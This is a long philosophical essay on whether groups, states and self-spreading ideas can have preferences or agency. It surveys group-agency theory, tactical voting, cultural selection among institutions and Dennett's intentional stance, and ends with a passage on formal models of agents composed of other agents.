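A theorem about judgments doesn't by itself show that a group has preferences, because a group with preferences must also pursue its aims when circumstances change. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, illustrates this requirement with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together and want the same thing. But if there had been a life raft on the beach, we couldn't work out from anything about the group as a group what it would have done. We could only guess what those particular people would have thought of. A company or a church has procedures for making new plans, and these stay in place when the staff change. There is therefore usually a fact about how it would respond to a new obstacle, which makes it much more like the chess program than the thermostat.

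Pettit also describes a procedure by which a group can keep its judgments consistent. The members vote on each question as it arises and compare the result with their earlier votes. If the result is consistent with those votes, they adopt it. If it isn't, they identify the smallest set of votes that conflict and discuss which to drop. A group that has accepted P and then Q, and now rejects "P and Q", could reverse any of the three judgments. The members' original votes do not determine which one. Pettit concludes that such a group has to make up its own mind, because no leader or majority settles its judgments for it.

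Once it has done so, he thinks, the group can commit itself to an attitude as well as report one. A man who says he intends to help may later say that he misjudged his own feelings. But if a company's authorised spokesperson announces that it intends to pay a supplier, the company cannot plead that it was mistaken about its intention, because the announcement created that intention. Suppliers, creditors and courts can hold it to its word.

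### Supervenience

List and Pettit insist that there is nothing in a group beyond its members and the way they organise themselves. The technical word for this is *supervenience*, which means that one set of facts cannot differ without some difference in another. If two groups hold different judgments, there must be some difference in what their members think or do.

This dependence can still leave room for judgments that belong to the group because, as List and Pettit point out in *Group agency and supervenience*, it need not work one question at a time. Imagine another company with three employees and the same decision to make. All three think the guard would work and the loss is bearable, but they also think the danger is trivial, so they all want to keep the rise, as A, B and C do. When they vote on the premises, they reject the one about danger, and this company keeps the rise. Employees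 at both companies have the same opinions about the rise, but the companies reach opposite decisions. To know what each company will decide, we need its members' judgments on all the questions.

A group's judgments also depend on the rule it uses to combine its members' views. Two groups with the same mix of views among their members can reach different judgments if one votes on premises and the other on conclusions. A group's judgments still supervene on facts about its members, provided those facts include which procedures the members accept, but they are not determined by adding up the members' views on each question separately.

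List and Pettit say this makes the group an extra thing that we need in our explanations, but *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that the inference is invalid. The objection is good in simple cases, where anybody who has the employees' ballots and the voting rule can work out what the company will do without considering what the company believes. But this doesn't prove that the company isn't an agent. Anybody with enough patience can work out a chess program's next move from its code, and most people would still say that the program is trying to win.

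### Corporations and states

The American philosopher Peter French reached a similar view of corporations without relying on a theorem. In "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) he argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure. It includes a chart of who holds which post and who answers to whom, and rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's own. He looked for many of these rules in the corporation's established policies. One of his examples is Gulf Oil's decision to join a uranium cartel. The executives who voted to join may each have had private reasons, such as ambition. But in French's view, if they voted in their official posts, by the proper procedure and in line with company policy, Gulf itself joined the cartel for its own reasons.

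French wanted to show that corporations can be morally responsible. His account explains well how a vote by several people becomes the act of a company, but it is less clear why the company's reasons should count as more than those of the earlier executives who wrote the policy. List and Pettit's example helps here, because the group can decide to give up the pay rise even if no employee, past or present, ever favoured giving it up.

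Specialists in international relations describe states as having beliefs, interests and identities, and usually treat this as a convenience. Alexander Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, took it literally. He rejected the view that a state is nothing but its individual members, and argued that states really are persons, in a thin sense of the word. (He also asked whether they might be alive or conscious, which are much bolder claims.)

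*Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, argues that he offers a false choice between treating the state as mere individuals and treating it as a person. It also questions whether any state is ever the perfect corporate agent he describes, and argues that such a state would be suspect if it existed. The doubt about perfection is well founded, as Justinian's trouble with the head of his own administration suggests. But individual people are often divided too, and we still think they have preferences. A state could be an agent to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how far its procedures align its offices.

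### Tactical votes

The philosopher Lars Moen is List and Pettit's most persistent critic. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) argues that we should not expect people to behave as they do in the safety example, where everyone votes honestly on the premises and then accepts a decision that everyone dislikes.

If A cares mainly about keeping the rise, A can vote that the guard wouldn't work, despite believing that it would. That premise then loses by two votes to one, and the company keeps the rise. B or C could do the same by voting against a premise that they accept. So the decision nobody wants goes through only if all three vote as they believe.

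Moen's own example is a committee deciding whether to give an academic a permanent post. All three members agree that she should get it only if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher. One thinks she is both, another thinks she is only a good researcher, and the third thinks she is only a good teacher. If they vote honestly on each premise, majorities accept both and she gets the post. If the two members who doubt her care most about the outcome, they will vote against both premises and she won't get it, which is also how a direct vote on the post would have gone. If those two care most about the reasons, Moen says, they will vote honestly on the premises. In a vote only on the post, they will vote to give it to her so that the committee accepts the merit they see in her. He concludes that the members' preferences determine the result and the voting rule makes no difference.

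The argument is convincing about people who care most about the outcome, who are probably the majority on such committees. It is weaker about those who care most about the reasons. If a member thinks the candidate is a good researcher but a bad teacher, voting for her makes the committee endorse her teaching as well, which is worth doing only if the member cares much more about the judgment on research.

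A better rule cannot remove the opportunity for tactical voting. Franz Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that, when the questions are connected, any rule that meets a few modest conditions and that no voter can manipulate makes one person a dictator. List and Pettit hope for an ethos in which colleagues approve of honest votes and disapprove of tactical ones. Moen replies that members would have to know what the others really think, care about their approval, and receive it for being honest. They are unlikely to receive it if most of their colleagues are voting tactically or are pleased with the result.

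He adds an example in which tactical voting leads a group to a false belief. A party with three members will support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts three premises: that emissions cause global warming, that cuts won't harm the economy, and that they won't intolerably restrict liberty. All three members believe that emissions cause warming, but two oppose the cuts for other reasons and, to be safe, vote against every premise. The party's official position is then that emissions do not cause warming, which none of its members believes. This will baffle anyone who regards the party as an agent that learns from evidence, though the members' motives readily explain it.

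### Useful fictions

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, adds that somebody has to decide what the group votes on. Whoever drew up the employees' ballot chose between a vote on the premises, in which they lose the pay rise, and a vote on the pay rise itself, in which they keep it. The person who set the agenda may therefore be responsible for what looks like the group's reasoning.

Moen relies on a principle that List and Pettit share, that we should ascribe no more mind to anything than we need to explain its behaviour. Since the members' aims and tactics are enough to explain what a group does, he regards the group agent as a fiction, though he allows that it can be a useful one. It is quicker to say "the company decided" than to describe a board meeting. Pretending that a group has one will can lend its decisions authority, and scholars can model two governments as two players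 in a game. List and Pettit compare a group's relation to its members with a person's relation to their neurons, and nobody explains a person's choice of career neuron by neuron. Moen replies that committee members, unlike neurons, have plans of their own.

The philosophy journal *Inquiry* published *Groups as fictional agents* and *Five elements of group agency* one after the other in 2025, but neither is a direct reply to the other. List and Pettit's side can answer in several ways.

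People don't always manipulate a rule when they can. How often they do surely varies. For example, a judge who must publish reasons has more to lose by denying something obvious than an employee with a secret ballot. Moen's examples show that we can't assume people vote honestly, but they are not evidence of how committees usually behave.

The example of the party that voted in January, June and September gives a better answer. Members can vote tactically on a premise only if they know what it will be a premise for, and in January perhaps nobody foresaw the question about other spending. By September the earlier decisions are public, and the party may be committed to cuts that none of its members would have chosen. The members can still reverse an earlier vote, as Pettit's procedure allows, but that could mean breaking a promise. Moen can say that the members keep the promise because they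 would lose votes by breaking it. This is plausible, but the explanation now depends on what the party has said and what others expect of it, as well as on what its members want.

Moen also objects to Pettit's procedure. When the members discuss which vote to drop, he says, all the reasoning goes on in their heads, and the outcome reflects bargaining between them. The first claim is true, and Pettit need not deny it. Moen is right about members who only bargain over their own preferences. But members who ask what the party can consistently say, given its record, may settle on something that none of them would have said on their own behalf.

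The case of the party and global warming calls for a different answer. Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, rejects the idea that an interpreter can ignore what happens inside a group. He still thinks that groups have attitudes, but he argues that our main evidence for them should be the beliefs and aims of the members who take part in the group's internal processes. An interpreter who follows this advice would find out about the tactical votes and could conclude that the party opposes the cuts and, as people also do, says whatever suits that aim. However, treating the group as an agent then no longer saves us from having to study its members, which was a large part of the idea's attraction for List and Pettit.

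### Where the view stops

Pettit counts states among group agents, along with firms, churches, trade unions and clubs. His account gives a fairly clear answer to the question that Scott's wording leaves open. A state wants whatever its authorised procedures adopt and its officials then carry out. The Southern states after Reconstruction therefore preferred a weaker government, even if many clerks and most of the population would have preferred a stronger one. Nyerere's Tanzania preferred its people to live in villages. On this view, a desire for legibility is a policy that only some states have.

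The account doesn't extend to markets. Moen reports that Pettit accepts that talk of what the bond market or the electorate thinks is sometimes only a metaphor. Wheat traders have never agreed on a procedure for deciding what the market believes. If some prices imply a good harvest and others a bad one, a trader may make money from the discrepancy, but it is nobody's job to ask which prediction the market should give up.

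Most cultures and ideologies, including communism, fall outside it as well, though organisations within them, such as a communist party, may be group agents. The Catholic Church can adopt a doctrine through its councils and pope, but Christianity as a whole has no procedure for doing so.

Pettit considers whether human beings could form an agent without meaning to. An ant colony or a beehive pursues its goals much as a single animal does, although the insects never agreed on them. He thinks people can't combine in this way because they don't act by reflex. We hold one another responsible for what we do, and expect a reason or an excuse. But someone who repeats a slogan also acts on purpose, and we can blame them for it, even if they don't know how this helps an ideology spread. Pettit would say that such a person isn't a member of a group agent, since members must at least foresee that they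 are contributing to what the group does. That follows from his definition of a group agent, but it doesn't rule out the kind of creature Valentine had in mind, which wouldn't need anyone's agreement.

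## The view that institutions and ideas acquire goals through selection

A creature that needs nobody's agreement could arise roughly as organisms did. Suppose that institutions or ideas come in several variants, that some variants last longer or spread faster than others, and that new copies resemble old ones. The variants that last longer or spread faster will become more common. After enough rounds of copying, most surviving variants will have features that help them last and spread, and they will look designed for that purpose. The variants' effect on the people involved matters to this process only so far as it changes how well they spread.

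The chain letter is a simple case. It contains a promise of luck for anyone who sends out copies and a threat of misfortune for anyone who throws it away. Both are false and the copying wastes time, but such letters circulated for much of the twentieth century. Somebody wrote the first one, but nobody needed to know which later changes of wording would produce the most copies.

### Memes and memeplexes

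The vocabulary for this idea comes from *The Selfish Gene* (1976), in which the biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word *meme* for any piece of culture that people copy from one another, such as a tune, a catch-phrase or a way of building arches. He thought memes do well if they last a long time and people copy them often and accurately.

One of his examples is celibacy. A gene that made people celibate would normally die out. But a rule of celibacy among priests can spread through teaching, because a priest without a family has more time to influence boys who may become priests themselves.

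Dawkins also noticed that memes can help one another. The threat of hell gives people a reason to keep believing in God, and praise for faith without evidence discourages them from testing either belief. Later writers called such a set of memes a *memeplex*. The memes need not have arisen together, as long as each spreads better when the others are present.

Dawkins warned, however, that talk of purpose was only a metaphor, for memes as much as for genes. People who say that ideas really have goals therefore need an argument beyond his.

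### Predators, partners and phenotypes

Valentine compares people to ants that cannot see an anteater clearly. He thinks some egregores are predators. They keep people frightened, angry or exhausted, and people in that state pass on ideas without examining them. He thinks others are symbiotic and spread because they are good for people. His examples are the curiosity behind mathematics and the way people train in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, where a student can't keep claiming that a hold works if everyone escapes from it.

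The distinction makes sense even if no creatures are involved. A recipe may spread because people like the food, and a rumour about poisoned food because it alarms them. But Valentine also says predatory egregores disrupt people *intentionally*. Elsewhere in the thread he says they have very little foresight, because they have to plan with the minds of people they have stupefied. It is hard to see how they could carry out the strategy he describes with so little foresight.

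Jan Kulveit's *Ontology for AI Cults and Cyborg Egregores* (2025) more carefully defines an egregore as the *phenotype* of a memeplex. A phenotype is the body and behaviour that an organism's genes help to produce, such as a fox's body and the way it hunts. Similarly, a memeplex may include a duty to convert strangers, and the egregore is the group of believers who try to convert them, compare results and change their approach. Kulveit thinks that only some memeplexes produce an egregore (chain letters presumably don't), because the believers must coordinate well enough for it to be useful to treat them as one thing with goals and beliefs.

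Kulveit places egregores on a scale from mutualism, where the people involved gain, to parasitism, where they only lose. A person is "possessed" when others can predict them better as a tool than as someone with aims of their own.

An important limit to the comparison with genes and bodies is that people can deliberately change their ideas, whereas a fox cannot edit its genes. A church council can rewrite a doctrine because the bishops have come to think it false, even if the change makes it less infectious. The better believers coordinate, the less reason we have to assume that they serve the spread of the ideas that brought them together.

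### War and taxation

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of selection among states, which does not rely on memes. "War made the state, and the state made war", he wrote in 1975. European rulers who fought their neighbours needed soldiers, food and money, so they set up treasuries, tax offices and the records needed to collect taxes. States that raised more could fight for longer, and they absorbed many that raised less. By Tilly's count, Europe had about five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900.

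In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) he stressed that hardly anyone had set out to build a national state. A king wanted to win the next war, and the tax office was a by-product that remained after the war ended. A state that didn't develop this way could disappear, as Poland did. Its nobles kept the king's army and revenue small, and Prussia, Austria and Russia divided the country between them in three stages, the last in 1795.

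This account fits two cases that counted against a general desire for legibility. If selection keeps registers in existence, they should decay where a state can survive without them. Mississippi's planters could let the government weaken because no neighbour was going to annex Mississippi, and Saudi Arabia could pay for its defence with oil.

But rulers could also see what had happened to Poland. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, its ministers reformed the army and the administration to avoid a worse defeat. In cases like this, fear of elimination produces the adaptation that elimination itself produces in biology, and the aim belongs to the ministers.

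### A constructed example

An invented example shows how much accurate copying matters. Ten per cent of polities have a registration system that burdens their subjects. The revenue from it lets these polities spread 1.2 times as fast as the rest, by conquering neighbours or founding colonies that inherit the system. No polity adopts it in any other way.

If every new polity copies its parent perfectly, the ratio of polities with the system to polities without it starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. After 12 generations the ratio is 1.2¹² ÷ 9, or about 0.99, so roughly half of all polities have the system. After 24 generations about 90% do. The subjects' dislike of the system slows its spread only if it leads them to rebel or leave.

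Now suppose that a fraction *u* of the polities that should have the system lose it each generation, because clerks die or a civil war burns the records. If *p* is the share that have it now, the share in the next generation is

*p*′ = 1.2*p*(1 − *u*) ÷ (1 + 0.2*p*).

The share stops changing when *p*′ equals *p*, which happens at *p* = 1 − 6*u*.

| Share that lose the system each generation | Where its share settles |
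| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 10% | 40% |
| One in six, or more | It dies out |

At 70%, for instance, the faster spread would raise the share to nearly 74% in one generation, and the 5% loss brings it back to 70%. If the loss exceeds one in six, the system disappears even though it still helps every polity that has it.

Real societies do lose institutions. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (2021) reports that societies have grown in scale and complexity more often than they have shrunk, and that people often fail to devise institutions that would prevent the decreases.

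### Copying errors

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and the founder of LessWrong, argued that competition among things that reproduce is not enough to produce complex adaptations. He started from an equation due to George Price, which in its simplest form is

change in the average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait).

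The covariance measures how strongly having more of the trait is associated with leaving more copies, and how much both vary. In the example with perfect copying, it is about 0.018 in the first generation, so the system's share rises from 10% to 11.8%. If copies don't resemble their originals, the equation needs a correction, which can cancel the gain.

Yudkowsky's main example is the corporation. Much of a firm's character comes from its senior people, and a firm can't copy its chief executive into a subsidiary. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate over only about four generations. DNA, by contrast, picks up roughly one error per hundred million bases in each generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can persist for the 768 generations it needs to spread, after which other genes can build on it. Incompetent firms go bankrupt, but that alone doesn't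 improve later firms, just as the disappearance of short-lived stars doesn't make later stars burn longer. Yudkowsky concludes that the complex features of firms come mostly from people who designed them.

In the 2022 thread, a commenter used this argument against Valentine. Ideas change much faster than genes, which Valentine had taken as a reason to expect powerful results. The commenter replied that a high rate of error also lowers the level of adaptation that selection can maintain, because complex machinery can't evolve if its parts keep breaking. In the constructed example, suppose the registration system has ten parts, is useless without all ten, and each part has a 2% chance of failing in a generation. About 18% of polities then lose the system each generation, which is more than one in six, so the system dies out.

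Valentine first answered that biological evolution matters because it is so much faster than geological change, and that cultural evolution outpaces biology in the same way. This doesn't address the objection, which is about accuracy. Valentine also answered that cultural evolution has produced civilisation, the Crusades and the Nazis. The commenter agreed that ideas have had enormous effects, but doubted whether selection had shaped those ideas, since some may become common by chance. Deliberate thought may also explain some of these effects, since the organisers of the Crusades did a good deal of planning.

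The objection has two weaknesses. First, some institutions are easy to copy accurately because they are written down. The medieval Church preserved much of Roman law in its own canon law, and the traders of Genoa later modelled a formal legal system on it. Second, some important changes are simple. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that a self-copying machine could overrun everything after a single mutation that removed its off switch. In government, an office with no closing date will tend to outlast one that parliament must renew every year. A country could accumulate permanent offices this way without any complex adaptation or anyone wanting so many.

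### Resemblance without copying

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that most culture spreads by copying. In his 2000 essay "An objection to the memetic approach to culture", he imagines showing someone a scribble for a few seconds and asking them to draw it from memory. A second person draws the first person's version, and so on. After a few steps the drawing looks nothing like the original. But if the first drawing is a five-pointed star, the tenth will probably be a star too, even if someone along the way drew it badly. This is because each person recognises a star and draws the one they already know how to draw.

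For Sperber, true replication requires the new item to get its resemblance from the old one. Copied drawings of a star resemble one another largely because of what is already in people's heads. He thinks people similarly rebuild many stories and customs from fragments, and that the rebuilt versions drift towards *attractors*, his term for forms that human minds find easy or interesting.

This solves the problem of copying errors, since people keep repairing them, but it also removes much of the reason for ascribing goals to the ideas. If people everywhere arrive at the same kind of ghost story because of how memory works, then we can explain the story's form by how their minds work, without assuming a history of competition among stories.

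The same is true of registers. Anyone who has to tax a hundred thousand strangers will eventually think of making a list. Suppose that in the constructed example the registration system gives no advantage in spreading, but each generation 6% of the polities that have it lose it and 14% of those without it invent it. Its share again settles at 70%. We therefore can't tell from the fact that most states keep registers whether selection or repeated invention is responsible.

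### Evidence for selection among groups

Evidence about what happened to particular groups is more useful. The ecologist Peter Richerson and his co-authors assembled a great deal of it in 2016 to argue for *cultural group selection*, the spread of customs because they help groups to compete. Such customs can spread when a group that has them replaces other groups, when outsiders imitate it, or when migrants join it.

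Selection among groups requires the groups to differ. Richerson and his co-authors measured this with *F*ₛₜ, the fraction of the variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same mix and 1 if the trait varies only between groups. A custom that harms the individuals who follow it can spread if its benefit to the group is more than (1 − *F*ₛₜ) ÷ *F*ₛₜ times the harm. When *F*ₛₜ is 0.01, the benefit must be more than 99 times the harm, but at 0.1 it need only be more than 9 times. Using surveys of beliefs and behaviour among nations, religions and smaller groups, they found values above 0.01 throughout and above 0.6 for some traits. Between neighbouring groups, cultural differences were about ten times as large as genetic ones. Groups therefore differ enough for selection among them to be possible, though differences in survey answers cannot show that any group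 prospered because of them.

Some of the historical evidence comes closer to testing this view. Researchers used the rate at which groups in Papua New Guinea broke up and lost their members to other groups to estimate that a helpful custom would take 500 to 1,000 years to reach most groups. That is too slow to explain institutions that cross a continent in a century, which more likely spread by imitation. American laser companies founded by former employees of existing firms inherited some of those firms' capabilities, so Yudkowsky was probably too pessimistic about inheritance between firms. Differences in birth rates explain which American Protestant churches grew in the twentieth century better than conversions do.

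The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, raid other ethnic groups for cattle. The average raid involves 315 men, most of them not close relatives, and their peers punish cowards. Such raids cause about half of all deaths among Turkana men. A custom that strengthens a group may therefore be very bad for many of its members. However, two of the three processes depend on people's own choices. Someone who moves to a better-governed country or copies a successful neighbour is pursuing their own aim.

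Barclay and Krupp (2016), in *The burden of proof for a cultural group selection account*, accept that such selection is plausible but say that Richerson and his co-authors have not shown it to be the primary cause of any trait. They would have to show that people acquired the trait through culture and that it directly caused some groups to do better than others. The Turkana evidence shows how punishment keeps up the raids, but not that neighbouring groups disappeared because they failed to punish cowards.

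In 2013, Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, and his co-authors tried to reproduce the rise of large states in a computer model. They divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares and gave each farming community a list of possible "ultrasocial" traits, which were norms and institutions that let very large numbers of people cooperate. Communities lost these traits much more easily than they gained them, so without war the traits would have stayed rare. Polities attacked their neighbours, and a polity's power rose with its size and its average number of ultrasocial traits. An attacker with power *A* beat a defender with power *D* with probability (*A* − *D*) ÷ (*A* + *D*), so an attacker three times as strong won half the time. The winner annexed a square and sometimes imposed its traits there. Imposing traits became more likely as cavalry and related military technology spread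 outwards from the edge of the Eurasian steppe.

Turchin and his co-authors compared where large states arose in the model with where they actually arose between 1500 BC and AD 1500. The model accounted for 65% of the variation. This fell to 48% when mountains gave defenders no advantage, and to 17% when military technology started in random places.

That is a good fit for so simple a model, and it is strong evidence that the steppe mattered. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, later found statistically that both factors in the title predict where large societies developed. But the cooperative traits were assumed, not observed, and cavalry could have produced larger empires simply by making conquest easier. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022) also reproduces much of this history, with a model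 in which farming states face confederations of steppe nomads, so more than one mechanism can evidently fit the historical map.

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues later ran a broader test in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022). Using Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence about past societies, they compared 17 possible causes of social complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. The best-supported combination was increasing agricultural productivity together with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC.

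The study used military technology as a proxy for the intensity of conflict, as Complexity Science Hub's *blossoms through time* explains. *Rise of the war machines* (2021) found that this technology depended on world population, contact between regions, iron-working and riding, while the size and sophistication of individual states made little difference. This helps the argument because it suggests that the causation doesn't run the other way, from large states to military technology. But if the technology also tracks contact between regions, it may measure the opportunity to copy foreign institutions as well as the danger of conquest. The evidence is also less independent than the number of studies suggests, since six of the eight quantitative studies of the evolution of social complexity counted in a 2026 review, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, use Seshat.

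### Elster's feedback loop

The social theorist Jon Elster thought that social scientists were far too ready to explain things by their benefits. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) he set out what it would take to explain an institution by its function for some group:

1. The institution has a certain effect.
2. The effect benefits the group.
3. The people who keep the institution going do not intend the effect.
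4. The group does not recognise the effect, or does not recognise what causes it.
5. The effect keeps the institution in being, through a causal loop that passes through the group.

Elster believed that very few functional explanations met all five conditions. Most omit the last, and stop once they have found somebody who benefits.

Tilly does supply a loop, in which registers bring in taxes, taxes pay for soldiers, and soldiers conquer land where the victor sets up more registers. The third and fourth conditions are harder to meet, because rulers knew that registers brought in taxes and kept them for that reason, which is an ordinary explanation by intention. The spread of the national state fits Elster's scheme better, because the kings who brought it about were thinking of the next war and did not intend to spread a form of state.

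Valentine's examples mostly lack the loop. He says that the phrase "Silence is violence" spread through the Black Lives Matter movement because it was evocative and helped the movement against its opponents. Both may be true, but to show that the slogan spread because it was useful to the movement, we would need to compare it with slogans that were just as memorable but less useful. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that it spread for other reasons and also happened to be useful.

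### Selected effects and preferences

Even if somebody establishes the loop for a particular institution, it doesn't follow that the institution prefers the effect that made it common. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach that is usually the sea, and selection favoured the habit because it took them to the water. Near a brightly lit hotel, they follow the light inland and die.

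Selection can produce creatures with flexible aims, since it produced the dog as well as the turtle. A thirsty dog tries its bowl, then whines at the door, then drinks from a puddle. The test for a flexible aim is still what a thing does when something blocks its usual route. The chain letter does nothing, while a church may respond to empty pews by changing its services. But the church's leaders have noticed the problem and discussed what to do, so it may already count as an agent on Pettit's account.

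The best candidate for having a preference through selection alone is a whole population of variants. When doctors use an antibiotic heavily, the bacteria become resistant without any bacterium aiming for resistance. Similarly, if a website bans one slogan, another may replace it without anyone planning the change. In both cases, the population reaches the same outcome by a different route.

The outcome is much less clear. Selection among slogans favours those that people repeat. One of these may be so offensive that opponents repeat it constantly, and the movement loses an election because of it. Selection among movements would then favour dropping the slogan. When the commenter asked Valentine whether a hypercreature's intelligence was in each believer or distributed among them, he answered "Both". But selection on ideas in single minds and selection on whole movements can favour opposite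 outcomes, and "the egregore wants to survive" could refer to either.

Selection also cannot favor a loss now because it will bring a gain later, whereas the chess program can give up a bishop to win the game. A registration system that was ruinous for three generations and profitable in the fourth would probably vanish before it became profitable, unless people who foresaw the profit kept it going.

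Selection among whole societies might eventually produce something more like the dog. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, asks whether societies are becoming individuals made of people, as animals are made of cells. The largest polity has grown from hundreds of people to more than a billion, and its members have become more specialised and less able to live apart from it. But a tree is also large, specialised and hard to take apart, and it has at most very simple preferences. Selection also needs many competitors and frequent deaths, but there are now only about two hundred states, and in most decades very few disappear.

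## The view that a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts it

Daniel Dennett thought that a thing can have beliefs and desires as long as we can reliably predict what it will do by supposing that it has them. It does not need the procedure that defenders of group agency look for, or the history of copying that defenders of selection look for. What it is made of and how it came about matter only so far as they affect whether the predictions come true.

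### Three stances

Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's material, as when we predict where a dropped laptop will land. From the *design stance*, we assume that the thing will do what its maker, or evolution, designed it to do. We can predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction fails if the clock is broken. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

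Daniel Dennett's usual example was a chess program. A decent player who assumes that the program wants to win can often predict its next move, and can nearly always rule out most of the legal ones, without tracing electric currents or reading the code.

### Real patterns

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett responded to the worry that this view makes agency a matter of our convenience. He argued that a pattern is real if someone could use it to describe or predict things more efficiently, even if nobody has noticed it. He printed several pictures of the same black bars with different amounts of random error. Each picture has 900 dots, so sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). In one picture, about 1% of the dots are wrong. We could send a short description of the bars and the positions of the nine wrong dots, at about 10 bits each, using little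 more than 90 bits in total. In the picture with the most error, describing the bars doesn't make the message any shorter, so no pattern is left.

Dennett extended his argument from patterns of dots to desires using the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. He imagined a vast arrangement of cells that works as a computer playing chess. We could predict its moves by calculating every cell at every step, or we could ask what a good chess player would do next and usually be right with hardly any calculation.

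In his 1981 essay "True Believers", Dennett imagined Martians who know all of physics and nothing about minds. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone. But he could have placed the same order with quite different movements, and the market would have responded in the same way. If the Martians don't see this, Dennett said, they have missed something real.

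Dennett held that if ascribing beliefs and aims to a system keeps predicting its behavior well in new conditions, there is no further fact about whether it truly has them. So it is partly a false choice to ask whether the system is really an agent or only behaves like one. There may also be no single right ascription. One analyst may say that a firm wants profit and often miscalculates, and another that it wants market share and rarely miscalculates. If the two descriptions are equally short and predict equally well, neither analyst is wrong.

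Moen would object that the members' own aims already explain what a group does. But on Dennett's view, it matters how much work that explanation takes. It takes little for a committee of three, because we can ask the members what they want, but an enormous amount for a firm with 100,000 employees. So the case for treating a group as an agent should usually get stronger as the group gets larger, provided that the predictions still come true.

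### Firms and crowds

The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen applied Dennett's approach to groups in "Organizations as True Believers" (2002) and *Groups as Agents* (2015). We regularly explain what organisations do by their beliefs and aims, and she argues that the success of these explanations is good evidence that organisations have beliefs and aims. We also hold organisations to standards of reason, and complain when a company's actions contradict its stated policy. If a supermarket chain learns that a rival is about to open across the road from one of its stores, we can expect it to cut prices there without knowing who sits on its pricing committee. If a committee of different people would have made the same cut, someone who knew only the members' biographies would be missing a pattern, as the Martians were.

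Jan Kulveit, who defines an egregore as the phenotype of a memeplex, uses the same test. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he calls a system an agent if describing it from the intentional stance is short and efficient. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" is short, but a physical description of the cat would be very long.

*Hierarchical Agency*, an interview with Kulveit conducted by Anthropic's chatbot Claude, discusses what distinguishes a real collective agent from agents who merely happen to be together. Claude suggested that a corporation is often easier to predict as something with strategies and beliefs about its market, while a random crowd is easier to predict from individual behaviour and the physics of crowds, and Kulveit agreed. To predict where people in a shopping centre will be at one o'clock, we need to know when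 people eat lunch and how wide the corridors are. Supposing that the crowd itself wants lunch doesn't improve the prediction. But when a carmaker's supplier goes bankrupt, we can predict that the firm will find a new one if we suppose that it wants to keep producing cars, even if we have no idea who at the firm will find it.

Agency comes in degrees. Kulveit's example of a weak agent is a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency of its own but much less than any of its members.

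### Agents made of agents

Kulveit says that he lacks a satisfactory answer to the question of what makes a collective agent, and that a good mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents is still missing. He has three requirements for one:

1. The objects at every level are of the same type. If the employees are agents in the theory, the firm must be one too. He calls such a theory *scale-free*.
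2. The theory is expressive enough for real situations, including conflict between levels and cases where the whole gains agency at its members' expense.
3. The objects represent something like beliefs and goals.

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine votes and preferences, fails the first requirement because it starts with agents and usually ends with something else, such as a decision or a contract. Cartesian frames, a formalism by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, describe how to divide an agent from its environment, but the objects in them have no goals, so the formalism cannot express that a country wants its citizens to be more patriotic. Game theory handles goals well, but mostly for parties on the same level, such as two firms or two states. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which Kulveit leads, therefore wants a "vertical game theory" for the relation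 between a whole and its parts.

Cults are a hard case. Kulveit thinks that a cult takes agency away from its members, but if asked, they say they approve of what they are doing. Their preferences match the cult's, so we will find nothing wrong if we look only for clashes between preferences.

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, is also looking for a theory of agency that works at every scale. In *Richard Ngo*, a profile for the MATS research programme, he says that existing theories are poor at describing agents that model one another, merge or make threats. The most developed version of his approach comes from Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent by a probability distribution over outcomes, *P*ᵢ, on the idea that an agent predicts the outcomes it tries to bring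 about. If outcome *o* happens, the agent's score is log *P*ᵢ(*o*). To form a group, they multiply the members' distributions, each raised to the power of its weight βᵢ, and rescale:

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^β₂ × … ÷ *Z*,

where the weights add up to 1 and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A member gains from joining if its expected score is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

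Suppose two partners are deciding what a bakery should specialise in, and have equal weight.

| | Bread | Cakes | Pies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First partner | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Second partner | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Bakery | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

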